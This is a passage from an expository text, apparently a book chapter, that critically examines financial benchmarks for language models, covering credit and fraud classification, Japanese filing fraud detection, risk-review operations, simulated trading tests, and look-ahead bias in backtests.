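Dou and colleagues cite FinBen as an example of the decision phase, but most of its datasets do not concern risk, price prediction or trading. Xie and colleagues sort its 24 tasks into seven categories: information extraction, textual analysis, question answering, text generation, risk management, forecasting and decision-making. The first four categories account for 23 of the 36 datasets. Of the rest, nine concern risk, three concern the direction of share prices, and one is a trading test. The later version in the NeurIPS proceedings adds six Spanish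 datasets, all for classification, question answering or summarising, which brings the first four categories to 29 of 42 datasets.

### Turning records into prompts

The nine risk datasets are tables of old records that researchers had already used to train conventional statistical models. Three cover loan applicants, two cover card fraud, two cover company bankruptcies and two cover insurance claims. *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few* (Feng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) turned the rows into prompts that each permit two answers, such as "yes" and "no" or "good" and "bad".

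When a dataset's columns have clear meanings, the prompt describes each row in words. A German loan application becomes a list of statements such as "The purpose is car (new)", and the model must judge whether the applicant is a good or bad credit risk. Other rows remain lists of numbers. In one card-fraud dataset, 28 columns are called V1 to V28 because a mathematical transformation has hidden what they measured. The prompt usually includes one simple solved example.

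GPT-4's best result on FinBen's risk tasks came from a dataset of Australian credit applications whose columns have meaningless names. This is surprising because a model may know something useful about people who borrow to buy cars, but it can't know what a column named "V14" means. GPT-4 may have found a pattern with the help of the solved example it was given, or it may have seen this widely used public dataset during training.

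### A score for rare events

Accuracy is even less useful here than on PhraseBank, because most of these datasets contain very few of the cases that matter. Only 0.17% of the transactions in the card-fraud table are fraudulent. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is designed to expose a model that gives the common answer every time. If "positive" means fraud, let $TP$ be the frauds that the model catches, $FN$ the frauds it misses, $FP$ its false alarms and $TN$ the honest transactions it leaves alone. Then

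$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A model that is always right scores 1, one whose answers are unrelated to the truth scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 transactions are fraudulent. One model labels all 1,000 legitimate, while another catches six of the frauds but wrongly flags 20 legitimate transactions.

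| Measure | Calls everything honest | Catches 6 frauds, with 20 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.976 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.985 | 0.981 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.36 |

The first model has an F1 of 0.995 on honest transactions and zero on frauds, so its weighted average is 0.99 × 0.995, or 0.985. Its MCC is 0/0, which researchers count as 0 by convention. A bank would much prefer the second model, but accuracy and weighted F1 both rank it lower.

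FinBen's results for card fraud show the same pattern. FinGPT and InternLM 7B both have an F1 of 1.00 and an MCC of 0.00, which is what a model would get by answering "no" to every question. Xie and colleagues don't specify which version of F1 they used for the risk tasks. Feng and colleagues write that they treated the larger class as positive, but their numbers fit a different measure, the weighted average. On the Taiwanese bankruptcy data, several models have an accuracy of 0.968, an MCC of zero and an F1 of 0.952. A model that calls every company solvent and is right 96.8% of the time has an F1 of 0.984 on solvent companies and a weighted average of 0.952. FinBen's table has 0.95 for the same dataset, so it very probably uses the weighted version too.

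### GPT-4 against trained models

FinBen's table cannot be used to judge GPT-4 on these tasks. It gives the model the same F1 (0.55) and MCC (−0.02) on eight of the nine risk datasets. This is an error, because datasets with such different shares of frauds and bankruptcies would not produce identical scores. The error remains in the proceedings version, and the values for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B repeat in the same way.

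Feng and colleagues report separate results for each dataset. They compare GPT-4 with the best conventional models from earlier research, each trained on labelled records for one particular task:

| Dataset | MCC of GPT-4 | MCC of best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, columns V1 to V28 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Card fraud, columns with names | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Polish bankruptcies | −0.03 | 0.57 |
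| Travel insurance claims | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is approaching the conventional models. The first row, which seems to support this, is probably the least reliable. GPT-4's accuracy on five of the six most unbalanced datasets is an exact multiple of 0.01, which suggests that they tested it on only about 100 cases from each. A sample of 100 card transactions would usually contain no frauds. If it contained one, and GPT-4 caught it while raising seven or eight false alarms, GPT-4's MCC would be between 0.32 and 0.34. Its lead over the conventional model may therefore depend on one transaction.

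The Polish result is more informative, because about 5% of those companies went bankrupt and the gap is very large. GPT-4 was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had no labelled records to learn from. But a bank usually has plenty of its own records, so it would want to know whether a language model can beat a conventional model trained on them.

Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 2-chat, on six of the datasets. Its MCC on the card-fraud data with named columns rose from −0.02 to 0.19. They left the Polish bankruptcy data and one of the insurance datasets out of the training, and the fine-tuned model scored 0.02 and −0.01 on these, no better than guessing. They still see potential for generalisation in the results.

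Wrong answers about credit or fraud can also be unfair to a group of customers. Feng and colleagues compared the models' true and false positive rates for men and women, and treated an average difference of more than 0.1 as a warning sign. For GPT-4, the difference was −0.27 on the card-fraud data with named columns, although the data showed little imbalance between men and women. If GPT-4's sample was as small as it seems, this result is more a reason to run a larger test than a firm finding.

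### Will the price rise or fall?

FinBen's three forecasting datasets contain share prices and tweets, and the model has to answer "Rise" or "Fall" for the closing price on a particular day. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Gemini had accuracies between 0.50 and 0.57. Their highest Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.04. GPT-4's best accuracy, 0.57, came with an MCC of only 0.02, so it probably beat a coin toss mostly by favouring the more common answer.

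Xie and colleagues conclude that language models lag behind traditional methods. The models did lag behind the best specialised system in the comparison, which had an accuracy of 0.59 and an MCC of 0.21 on one dataset, but simple methods were no better than GPT-4. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the input figures into a probability, scored 0.52 or 0.53 on all three datasets. Much of the difficulty comes from the task itself, since other investors have usually already acted on the same prices and tweets.

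These results cover models from 2024 and earlier, so they are weak evidence about current models. They are also a poor guide to profit, because a correct forecast counts the same whether the price moves by 0.1% or 10%. A model that is right on 11 days out of 20 can lose money if the largest movements come on the other nine.

### Fraud and earnings in Japanese filings

*EDINET-Bench* (Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can detect accounting fraud, predict whether a company's profit will rise or fall the following year, and identify its industry. The models read the main contents of Japanese companies' annual reports, about 30,000 tokens each. Three members of the team later built JFinBench.

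To find fraudulent reports, the researchers collected 6,712 corrections that companies had filed over ten years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified 668 of them as fraud-related based on the stated reasons. The researchers read these 668 and found that fewer than 5% seemed to be about something else. They drew the reports labeled non-fraudulent at random from other filings, so some of these may contain undiscovered fraud.

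The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For the fraud task, it is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen fraudulent report a higher fraud probability than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives each model's best result from three versions of the input, ranging from a summary of key figures to the full set of tables and text:

| Model | Training on labelled reports | AUC, fraud | AUC, next year's profit |
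|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Yes | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.67 | 0.65 |

A random forest using only the summary figures achieved the best fraud score. This method combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which splits the reports by thresholds such as "total assets below a certain amount". With 224 test reports, each fraud score has a margin of error of roughly 0.065, so the table doesn't establish that the random forest is better than Claude. It does show that reading the whole report gave the language models no clear advantage over a statistical method that takes little compute.

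Adding the text to the tables helped some models, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fraud detection score from 0.63 to 0.73. But some models justified their answers by citing a well-known auditor, which reflects the kind of company more than the quality of its bookkeeping. Logistic regression seems to have relied on a similar signal, since it tended to classify large companies as honest.

GPT-5's fraud results also show that a model can have some ability to rank reports by fraud risk but still classify them poorly. Its probabilities had an AUC of 0.67, but its yes-or-no answers had an MCC of only 0.07, compared with 0.38 for the random forest. GPT-5 apparently used the wrong threshold for calling a report fraudulent. An auditor could still use its probabilities to choose which reports to read first.

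More than half of the test reports are fraudulent, a far higher share than an auditor would see. The 668 fraud cases make up only 1.6% of the roughly 41,700 annual reports they were drawn from. Suppose a detector of similar quality flags 70% of fraudulent reports and 30% of honest ones. On the test set, about 74% of its flags would be correct. In 1,000 reports with the full collection's fraud rate, it would catch 11 of 16 frauds and wrongly flag 295 honest reports, so fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct.

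GPT-5 clearly outperformed the statistical models at predicting next year's profit. GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.41, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test reports all come from financial years that began after 1 January 2020, while the statistical models were trained on earlier ones, so the pandemic may have made their training data a poor guide. GPT-5 may have learned from its training data how some of these companies fared. To check for such knowledge in seven other models, Sugiura and colleagues asked them to name companies from the companies' financial figures, and none was right more than 5% of the time. They did not report this check for GPT-5.

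The researchers conclude that giving a model an annual report is not enough to detect fraud. Fraud investigators can also examine receipts, meeting minutes and the reports of similar companies. An auditor had already approved the published accounts, which may not contain all the evidence of fraud.

### Classifying a risk and reviewing a case

All the tasks above are classification tasks, in which the model receives a fixed set of information and chooses a label. Before a bank's risk department can label Marlow's loan application, a reviewer has to check that the contract and the accounts refer to the same company, extract the relevant figures and find out which rules apply. The accounts may not show whether the two large customers postponed their orders or cancelled them, in which case the reviewer should ask for the correspondence before grading the loan. Finally, someone has to write an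 opinion that a colleague can check.

*FinRiskAtlas* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) tested these steps separately, using a Chinese-language benchmark of 9,742 questions. Nearly half test knowledge of subjects such as money laundering and trade finance. The other 5,063 cover 11 review operations, including deciding whether two records describe the same person, extracting fields from a document, grading a risk, choosing the applicable legal provisions and drafting an opinion. For each operation, experts specified in advance the information the model may see, the decision it must make, the answer format and the scoring method.

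Zhong and colleagues ranked 33 model configurations on each operation and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.42 across all pairs of operations. The correlation between matching institutions and grading risks was −0.03, so a model's rank on one did not help predict its rank on the other.

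This matters to a firm that chooses a model by its knowledge score. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average on the knowledge questions, 80.69. Choosing it for every operation would have had these consequences:

| Operation | Gemini 3 Flash | Best model | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading risks | 76.78 | 76.78 | 0 |
| Matching institutions | 93.60 | 93.60 | 0 |
| Predicting legal outcomes | 59.68 | 68.15 | 8.47 |
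| Calculating | 75.00 | 86.21 | 11.21 |
| Extracting information | 67.96 | 85.97 | 18.01 |

Kimi K3 scored only 0.01 points below Gemini on knowledge. If it had come first, the firm would have lost 11.54 points on extraction, and its largest loss would have been 15.90 points, on choosing legal provisions. The 18.01-point loss is therefore partly due to chance, since the two models nearly tied, but the firm would have lost many points with either one.

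Chance variation in the scores also makes the operations look less related than they are. Zhong and colleagues ran each model once, and the calculation test has only 58 questions, so the gap of 11.21 points amounts to six or seven answers. Most models scored between 70 and 77 on grading risks, and a few different answers could change their order considerably. The gap on extraction is less likely to be due to chance, since that test has 249 documents.

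Some low scores may have little to do with skill. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.19 on knowledge but 50.80 on deciding whether two records describe the same person, where a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 76.40. Replies that the scoring program can't interpret count as wrong, so the form of Claude's answers may be the cause, as with the zeros on FinQA. Knowledge scores were still useful for drawing up a shortlist, since the ten models that scored highest on knowledge included the best model for eight of the 11 operations.

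### Deciding whether the evidence is sufficient

For a second test, Zhong and colleagues reconstructed 680 moments from 104 completed reviews at one company. For each moment, the model sees the file as it stood then and either proceeds or asks for one more piece of evidence. The answer key is what the human reviewer did next. Reviewers asked for more evidence in 583 cases and proceeded in 97.

As with card fraud, the imbalance lets a model that always asks agree with the reviewers 85.74% of the time, and none of the 33 configurations did better. Zhong and colleagues therefore also average the agreement rates for cases where the reviewer asked and cases where the reviewer proceeded, so a model that always asks scores 50%. Kimi K3 had the highest balanced score, 59.46%. It asked in 89% of the cases where the reviewer asked, but proceeded in only 30% of the cases where the reviewer proceeded.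 Its MCC works out to about 0.19.

Models were much better at choosing what evidence to request. For each moment in a review, experts identified the missing evidence that turned up later. A model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then gave each request 1 point if it matched one of these needs, half a point if it was relevant but incomplete, and 0 if it was unrelated. One request earned half a point because it covered only some of the doubts about whether a shop was genuine.

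Qwen3.7-Max made the best requests, averaging 0.88 when it asked in the right cases. However, it asked in only 58% of the cases where it should have, and counting the rest as zero reduces its score to 0.51. Ling-2.6-1T had the highest score on this combined measure, 0.80, because it asked in 97% of those cases. The measure excludes the 97 cases in which the reviewer proceeded, and Ling recognised only seven of them, so a bank that used Ling to review loans would get sensible questions but many unnecessary delays.

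A model that disagrees with the reviewer is not always wrong, because the answer key reflects one company's practice and another company might accept more risk or demand more documents. The test also doesn't show what would have happened if someone had acted on a model's request. A question that matches none of the later evidence scores zero, even if its answer would have exposed a problem the original reviewers missed.

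## Simulated trading

A bank that lends to Marlow Pumps makes one decision, but someone who trades its shares has to decide again every day, starting with the portfolio that yesterday's decisions produced. Benchmarks test trading with a backtest, a simulation that replays past market data and lets a strategy trade on it.

### How the agent trades

*FinMem* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that trades one company's shares once a day. Xie and colleagues used this agent for FinBen's trading test, and the InvestorBench agent extends it.

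Each day the model summarises new documents about the company and stores the summaries in a memory with three layers. News goes into the shallow layer, quarterly reports into the intermediate one and annual reports into the deep one. When the agent has to decide, a program scores every stored item for recency, relevance to the question and importance, and puts the five best items from each layer into the prompt. An item that is $d$ days old has a recency score of

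$$e^{-d/Q}$$

where $Q$ is 14 for the shallow layer, 90 for the intermediate layer and 365 for the deep layer. Two weeks after Marlow's profit warning of 3 March, the news item would score 0.37, while an annual report published on the same day would still score 0.96.

The importance score is cruder. The program picks each item's starting score at random from 40, 60 and 80, with higher scores more likely in the deeper layers, and reduces it every day. Four out of five news items start at 40 and lose 10% a day, and the program deletes any item whose score falls below 5. It would therefore probably delete Marlow's warning after 20 days, although the postponed orders could affect profits for much longer. An item that contributes to a successful decision gains points and can move to a deeper layer.

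The prompt also contains the recent price trend and a description of the investor the model should imitate. This investor can be risk-seeking, risk-averse or a mixture of the two, becoming cautious after losses. The model answers "buy", "sell" or "hold", gives a reason and lists the memories it used.

In the warm-up period before the test, the agent uses its memories to write an explanation of each price change, but makes no trades. The model's parameters don't change, so the agent keeps what it learns as text that it can retrieve later.

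A trading simulation has to set a price for each order. FinMem and InvestorBench show the model the day's closing price and calculate its profit from that same price to the next day's close. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that an order based on a closing price can't normally be filled at that price. The return formula also leaves out commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices.

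Such simplifications can change which model ranks first. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) tested five language models and seven simple strategies on the same artificial prices, first with immediate fills and then with delays, partial fills and higher costs. In a volatile market with two assets, the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.21, compared with 0.82 in a calm market. Both estimates are uncertain, and the rankings were more stable with ten assets.

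### Return, Sharpe ratio and drawdown

Suppose that a portfolio is worth 100 at the start and 110, 99 and 108.9 at the end of the next three days. Its cumulative return is the total change in value:

$$\frac{108.9 - 100}{100} = 8.9\%$$

Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low. Here the peak is 110 and the low is 99:

$$\frac{110 - 99}{110} = 10\%$$

A portfolio that rose steadily to 108.9 would have the same return and no drawdown. Many investors would prefer it, especially if they might need the money on the second day.

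The Sharpe ratio is the average return minus the risk-free return, divided by the standard deviation of the returns, which measures how much they vary. The three daily returns in the example are 10%, −10% and 10%. Their average is 3.3% and their standard deviation is 11.5%, so if the risk-free return is zero, the daily Sharpe ratio is 0.29. Researchers usually multiply this by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, which gives 4.6. Yu and colleagues note that investors typically consider a ratio above 2 excellent, but a ratio based on three days is almost useless for predicting performance over the next three.

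FinMem and InvestorBench use a different formula for the return. They add up the logarithms of the daily price changes, each multiplied by the action $a_t$ that the model chose:

$$\sum_t a_t \ln\frac{p_{t+1}}{p_t}$$

For the example portfolio, this gives 8.5% instead of 8.9%. The difference grows with the size of the movement. In the FinMem test, the published return from holding shares in Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, is −30.0%, but a shareholder would have lost about 26% of their money.

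In FinBen, "sell" also seems to count as a short position, a bet that gains when the price falls. Holding Tesla shares returned −25.2137%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo returned exactly +25.2137% on Tesla with the same volatility. A model would get this result by answering "sell" every day if each one were a short. A model that is too pessimistic can therefore lose money in a rising market, where an ordinary investor who had sold would only miss the gains.

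### FinBen's ten stocks

FinBen's trading test covers ten US-listed stocks. Its main comparison is with buy-and-hold, which means buying at the start and doing nothing until the end. These are the average results for some of the models:

| Strategy | Return | 95% confidence interval | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.19% ± 25.27 | 2.92% to 53.46% | 18.34% |
| Gemini | 14.95% ± 28.04 | −13.09% to 42.99% | 20.13% |
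| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.48% ± 22.23 | −17.75% to 26.71% | 28.83% |
| Buy-and-hold | −4.00% ± 22.39 | −26.39% to 18.39% | 30.67% |
| GPT-4o | −5.54% ± 19.12 | −24.66% to 13.58% | 29.96% |

Xie and colleagues left out models with fewer than 70 billion parameters because these had trouble following the instructions and simply held their position.

The intervals for GPT-4 and buy-and-hold overlap between 2.92% and 18.39%. The overlap alone neither establishes nor rules out that the two strategies have the same underlying average. If the two sets of results were independent, the margin of error on the 32.2-point difference would be about 33.8 points, so the interval for the difference would just include zero.

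Both strategies traded the same ten stocks, so their results are not independent, and much of the width of each interval comes from differences between those stocks. Comparing the strategies stock by stock removes this variation. GPT-4 beat buy-and-hold on all ten stocks, and its average lead, calculated from the published returns for each stock, was 30.6 points, with an interval from about 8 to 53. This is considerably stronger evidence of an advantage than the overlapping intervals. GPT-4o beat buy-and-hold on five of the ten, so its results show no sign of an advantage.

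The stock-by-stock calculation still treats the ten stocks as independent evidence, although shares often rise and fall together. It also doesn't cover other months.

FinBen's GPT-4 results for Tesla, Netflix, Amazon, Microsoft and Coinbase almost certainly reuse runs from the earlier FinMem paper, which also tested these five stocks. GPT-4's maximum drawdown is the same to four decimal places in both papers for all five, and the Netflix returns match as well. Yu and colleagues ran FinMem on GPT-4 Turbo with a setting that adds randomness to its answers, so a fresh run would be very unlikely to reproduce months of trading so exactly.

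Yu and colleagues ran the agent with all three risk settings and reported the one with the highest return in the test period. The choice of setting can make a large difference. In a separate test on Tesla stock in the second half of 2022, the mixed setting returned 54.7%, the risk-averse one −12.5% and the risk-seeking one −19.4%. Yu and colleagues repeated each trial five times, but Xu and colleagues note that repetition does not correct for choosing the setting after seeing the results.

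Xie and colleagues don't mention giving the other models the same choice. Their published prompt describes the investor as risk-seeking after both gains and losses, which may be a misprint for the mixed setting. GPT-4 also beat buy-and-hold on the five stocks that FinMem did not cover, so selection may not explain all of its lead. But the gap of almost 34 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is poor evidence that GPT-4 was the better trader.

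### InvestorBench's three markets

InvestorBench (December 2024) extends the FinMem design to 13 models and tests them on seven stocks, two cryptocurrencies and an exchange-traded fund. For the stocks, the warm-up period is July to September 2020, and trading runs from 1 October 2020 to 6 May 2021.

Li and colleagues describe the task formally as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under incomplete information. The market has a part that the agent can observe and a part that it can't. For Marlow, prices and published accounts belong to the first part, and the two customers' real intentions belong to the second. Each day the agent receives observations, updates its written reflections and chooses an action. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$, the rule that turns a prompt into an action, with the highest expected total profit:

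$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \alpha^t R_t^{\pi}\right]$$

$R_t^{\pi}$ is the profit or loss on day $t$, and $\alpha$ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later profits count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible outcomes, but a backtest covers only the one market history that took place. Li and colleagues ran each model five times and reported a median result, which reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers but not in the market.

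The returns for OpenAI's o1-preview on the seven stocks were:

| Stock | Buy-and-hold | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Johnson & Johnson | 13.9% | 13.6% |
| UVV | 36.6% | 41.5% |
| Honeywell | 33.3% | 13.2% |
| Tesla | 39.2% | 34.5% |
| Apple | 10.8% | 8.2% |
| NIO | 52.2% | 32.4% |

Of the seven stocks, o1-preview outperformed a buy-and-hold strategy only on Microsoft and UVV. On Honeywell it made 13.2%, while buying and holding returned 33.3%. All seven stocks rose over the period, so a day without shares was likely to reduce returns, and short selling was likely to reduce them more.

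Li and colleagues conclude that proprietary models trade stocks better than open ones, but the returns they report do not support this. The column of averages in their table is supposed to cover all seven stocks but covers only Tesla, Apple and NIO. Averaged over all seven, buy-and-hold returned 28.8%. The three proprietary models returned 32.5% (GPT-4), 26.5% (GPT-4o) and 22.9% (o1-preview), while two large open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B, returned 33.1% and 32.6%.

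The other markets produced different rankings. Palmyra-Fin, the specialist financial model, lost 20.8% on bitcoin, while buy-and-hold gained 21.8%. On the fund, it had the best return of all, 24.8%, compared with 2.1% for buy-and-hold. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that funds require proprietary models. A firm that chose a model by its results in one of these markets would have had little basis for predicting its results in another.

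### Sentiment labels inside the trading task

GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the news in InvestorBench "positive", "negative" or "neutral" in advance. The trading task therefore includes a language task, classifying the news, that an older model has already done. The trading model receives these labels but can classify the news differently.

Li and colleagues print some of the agent's memories about Tesla for 5 March 2021, when the share price was falling sharply. A report that Tesla was losing market share to Ford's electric Mustang is labelled "negative", and a report of a 78% rise in Tesla registrations in Germany is labelled "positive". An item about a Banksy artwork that someone burned and sold as a digital token is also labelled "positive", though its relevance to Tesla's profits is unclear.

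According to Li and colleagues, GPT-4 and o1-preview consistently chose "sell" that day by relying on the price trend and their own earlier reflections, while Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-67B gave different answers in repeated trials. If so, the test partly rewards knowing when to ignore the labels. A model that trusted them would have done worse even if it reasoned well from its inputs.

### StockBench's portfolio

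Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *STOCKBENCH*, gave each agent $100,000 and let it divide the money among 20 large US companies from the Dow Jones index. The main test covers 82 trading days, from 3 March to 30 June 2025. They chose recent dates because GPT-5 could recall, without searching, how Apple's shares had moved in 2021.

Each morning the agent goes through four steps:

1. It reviews all 20 stocks, with their opening prices, up to five recent news articles for each, its current holdings and its own actions over the past week.
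2. It picks some of them for closer study and receives figures such as the ratio of share price to earnings.
3. It decides whether to increase, reduce or keep each holding, and by how many dollars.
4. A program converts the dollar amounts into shares at the opening price. If the agent has tried to spend more than it has, it must revise its orders.

There are no trading costs. The baseline divides the money equally among the 20 stocks on the first day and leaves it there. These are some of the results, averaged over three runs:

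| Strategy | Return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 2.5% | 14.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.9% | 11.8% |
| Buy-and-hold | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 13.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −2.8% | 14.4% |

Eight of the 13 models had a higher return than buy-and-hold, and all 13 had a smaller drawdown, even though the abstract says that most models struggle to beat it. But the margins are small. The best and worst models are 5.3 points apart, and *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found that two runs of the same model ended 5.2 points apart on average in a different backtest.

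Small differences in returns also weaken the evidence that the models made good use of the news. Kimi K2's return fell from 1.9% to 1.4% when Chen and colleagues removed the news, and to 0.6% when they also removed the company figures. They conclude that both sources matter, but Kimi K2's returns had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points across three runs with the full information, so either drop could easily be due to chance.

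The choice of stocks and months had larger effects. Kimi K2 lost 4.6% when it could trade only five stocks and gained 3.2% with ten. Chen and colleagues also compared a falling market, from January to April 2025, with a rising one, from May to August. Every model did worse than buy-and-hold in the falling market and better in the rising one, and GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first. The smaller drawdowns in the main test are therefore weak evidence that these models can protect a portfolio in a downturn. An agent that keeps some of its money in cash will usually have a smaller drawdown even if it didn't predict the fall in prices.

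### What trading adds to an examination

GPT-5 answered 94.3% of the Level II questions correctly in the CFA study by Patel and colleagues, but in StockBench it earned slightly less than an investor who did nothing. These results are compatible because the tasks differ in several ways.

In trading, unlike in an examination, earlier decisions can limit later ones. If a StockBench agent spends all its cash on Monday, it can't buy on Tuesday without selling something first. Earlier decisions matter less in FinMem and InvestorBench, because their return formula counts each day's action separately. A "buy" on Tuesday earns the same whether the agent bought or sold on Monday, so Monday's choice affects later returns only through the agent's memory and its later decisions.

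A trader also has to act before anyone knows the outcome, so an agent must decide how much to risk on a judgement that may be wrong. Multiple-choice questions do not test this skill. StockBench tests it directly by having the agent choose an amount for each stock, while FinMem and InvestorBench test it only crudely because they limit the agent to three actions.

Finally, some mistakes matter more than others, because the score depends on how far the price moves as well as on its direction. This brings the score closer to what an investor cares about, but it also means that a few days can decide the result. The agents in FinMem and InvestorBench have to give a reason for every trade, but the reason doesn't affect the score. An agent that bought Tesla because of the Banksy story would earn as much as one that bought it after studying the company's sales.

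## What a trading return says about skill

In FinBen's trading test, GPT-4 earned 28% on ten stocks while an investor who bought and held them lost 4%. Anyone who concludes from this that the model makes good trading decisions relies on four premises:

1. The model did not already know how prices would move.
2. It saw only information that was public when it had to decide.
3. It earned more than its exposure to broad market movements would have earned.
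4. The test was large enough to make luck an unlikely explanation.

If any of these is false, even a large profit is weak evidence of skill. Many published tests do not show that all of them are true. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of trading agents. Only 50 reported splitting their data chronologically, and only 47 reported trading costs. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) scored eight well-known systems against five minimum standards, and none met more than two.

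### What the model remembers

Look-ahead bias occurs when information from after a decision inflates the result. One source is contamination, since a model trained on later news may have learned how prices moved.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five trading agents, including FinMem, on GPT-4o, which has a training cutoff of October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in the middle of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024. The market rose about 13% or 14% in both periods, but every agent's returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later one, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

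The paper describes the later profits as "a statistical zero", although the agents kept between 28% and 50% of their earlier returns. Two periods with the same market return can differ in other ways, such as which stocks led the rise, so this comparison can't prove that memory caused the drop.

An experiment with two small open models is better evidence of the mechanism, because Li and colleagues deliberately trained them on the test period so that the models could memorize it. They fine-tuned the models on stock data from 2020 to 2022 and tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. Accuracy fell by about a fifth on data outside the training set.

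In a third test, the researchers altered the news, prices and company figures in the prompt, and FinMem still gave the same prediction 82% of the time. They attribute this to memory, but an agent that nearly always recommends buying would also give the same answer to altered inputs.

Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, measured memory more directly, using 598 earnings announcements by 56 large US companies. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's ticker symbol and the dates, with no news or prices, and asked whether the shares would beat the S&P 500 around the announcement. The model answered correctly for 59.2% of the announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. Always answering "yes" would have been correct about 52% of the time.

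The first figure is very unlikely to be luck. The size of the drop is less certain, because only 137 announcements came after the cutoff and the 5.9-point difference has a margin of error of about 9.5 points. The contrast is clearer in the model's trades. It traded on 173 of the earlier announcements and made money, but made no trades on the 137 later ones. Over all 598 announcements, it was right 57.9% of the time when given no information, while no agent that could read the headlines and figures did better than 54.5%.

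A model can also profit from what it remembers. An agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 32.6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per announcement before its cutoff when it could see the company's name, but only 1.4 when Wang hid the names and dates. After the cutoff, it lost 25.5 basis points per announcement with the names visible. For the three other models with full results, the names changed the result by at most 7 basis points. A model may therefore remember a period without using that knowledge to trade, so a backtest on a period before the cutoff isn't always inflated.

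### Hiding names and dates

Hiding the company's name is a simple but unreliable remedy. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that models can work out hidden names and dates from small clues, and that telling them to ignore what they learned about later events doesn't help. In an experiment with GPT-3.5 described in the survey, hiding names improved returns even in the period covered by the training data, apparently because the model's general associations with a company had distorted its reading of the headlines more than its memory had helped. The difference in returns between a named test and a blind one therefore combines the effect of memory with the effect of this distortion.

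A more thorough solution is to train a separate model for each year, using only text published by then. One such family, ChronoGPT-Instruct, produced a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two models without this restriction. Ren and colleagues conclude that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability was genuine. This method requires a great deal of training, and researchers can't use it to test the commercial models that firms want to use.

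### News from after the close

A backtest's data can also give the agent information from the future. Suppose Marlow's shares trade in New York, where the market closes at 16:00, and the company issues its profit warning at 16:05 on 3 March. A dataset that records only the date will put the warning next to that day's closing price. An agent in the backtest can then read the warning and sell at the closing price, which was set five minutes before the warning was issued.

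Wang's benchmark rta-bench-1 shows how much this can matter, using a simple rule that needs no language model. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline says that the company beat expectations or raised its outlook, and bets against it after a miss or a cut. These are the results for 2026:

| How the backtest handles news | All trades, average | Headlines published after the close, average |
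|---|---|---|
| Matches headlines to prices by date, trades at that day's close | +32.0 basis points | +103.0 basis points |
| Uses the minute of publication, trades at the next opening price | −6.7 basis points | −8.3 basis points |

The 178 headlines that appeared after the close account for most of the difference. Much of the error comes from filling orders at the closing price, which was set before those headlines appeared. When Wang gave two agents the evening's headlines too early but filled their orders at the next morning's price, their returns did not improve measurably, because that price already reflected the news. FinMem and InvestorBench trade at the closing price just shown to the model, so they would be vulnerable to this error if their data included evening news under the same date.

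In rta-bench-1, a program searches for such leaks by taking a recorded run and replacing all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones. If anything in the model's earlier prompts changes, information from the future must have reached them. Wang tested the program by planting 48 leaks. With three fixed check days per period, it missed 12 leaks, all in 2026, because the agents made no decisions on the 2026 check days. It caught all 48 when Wang moved the checks to decision days.

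Avoiding leaks is harder when an agent builds the backtest itself. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a language model playing an investor who reveals the details of a trading strategy only when asked. The agent must find the data on the web, test the strategy without using information from after a cutoff date, and deliver a report. Programs then check the date of every row of data, check that each trade follows its signal, and recalculate the reported return from the list of trades.

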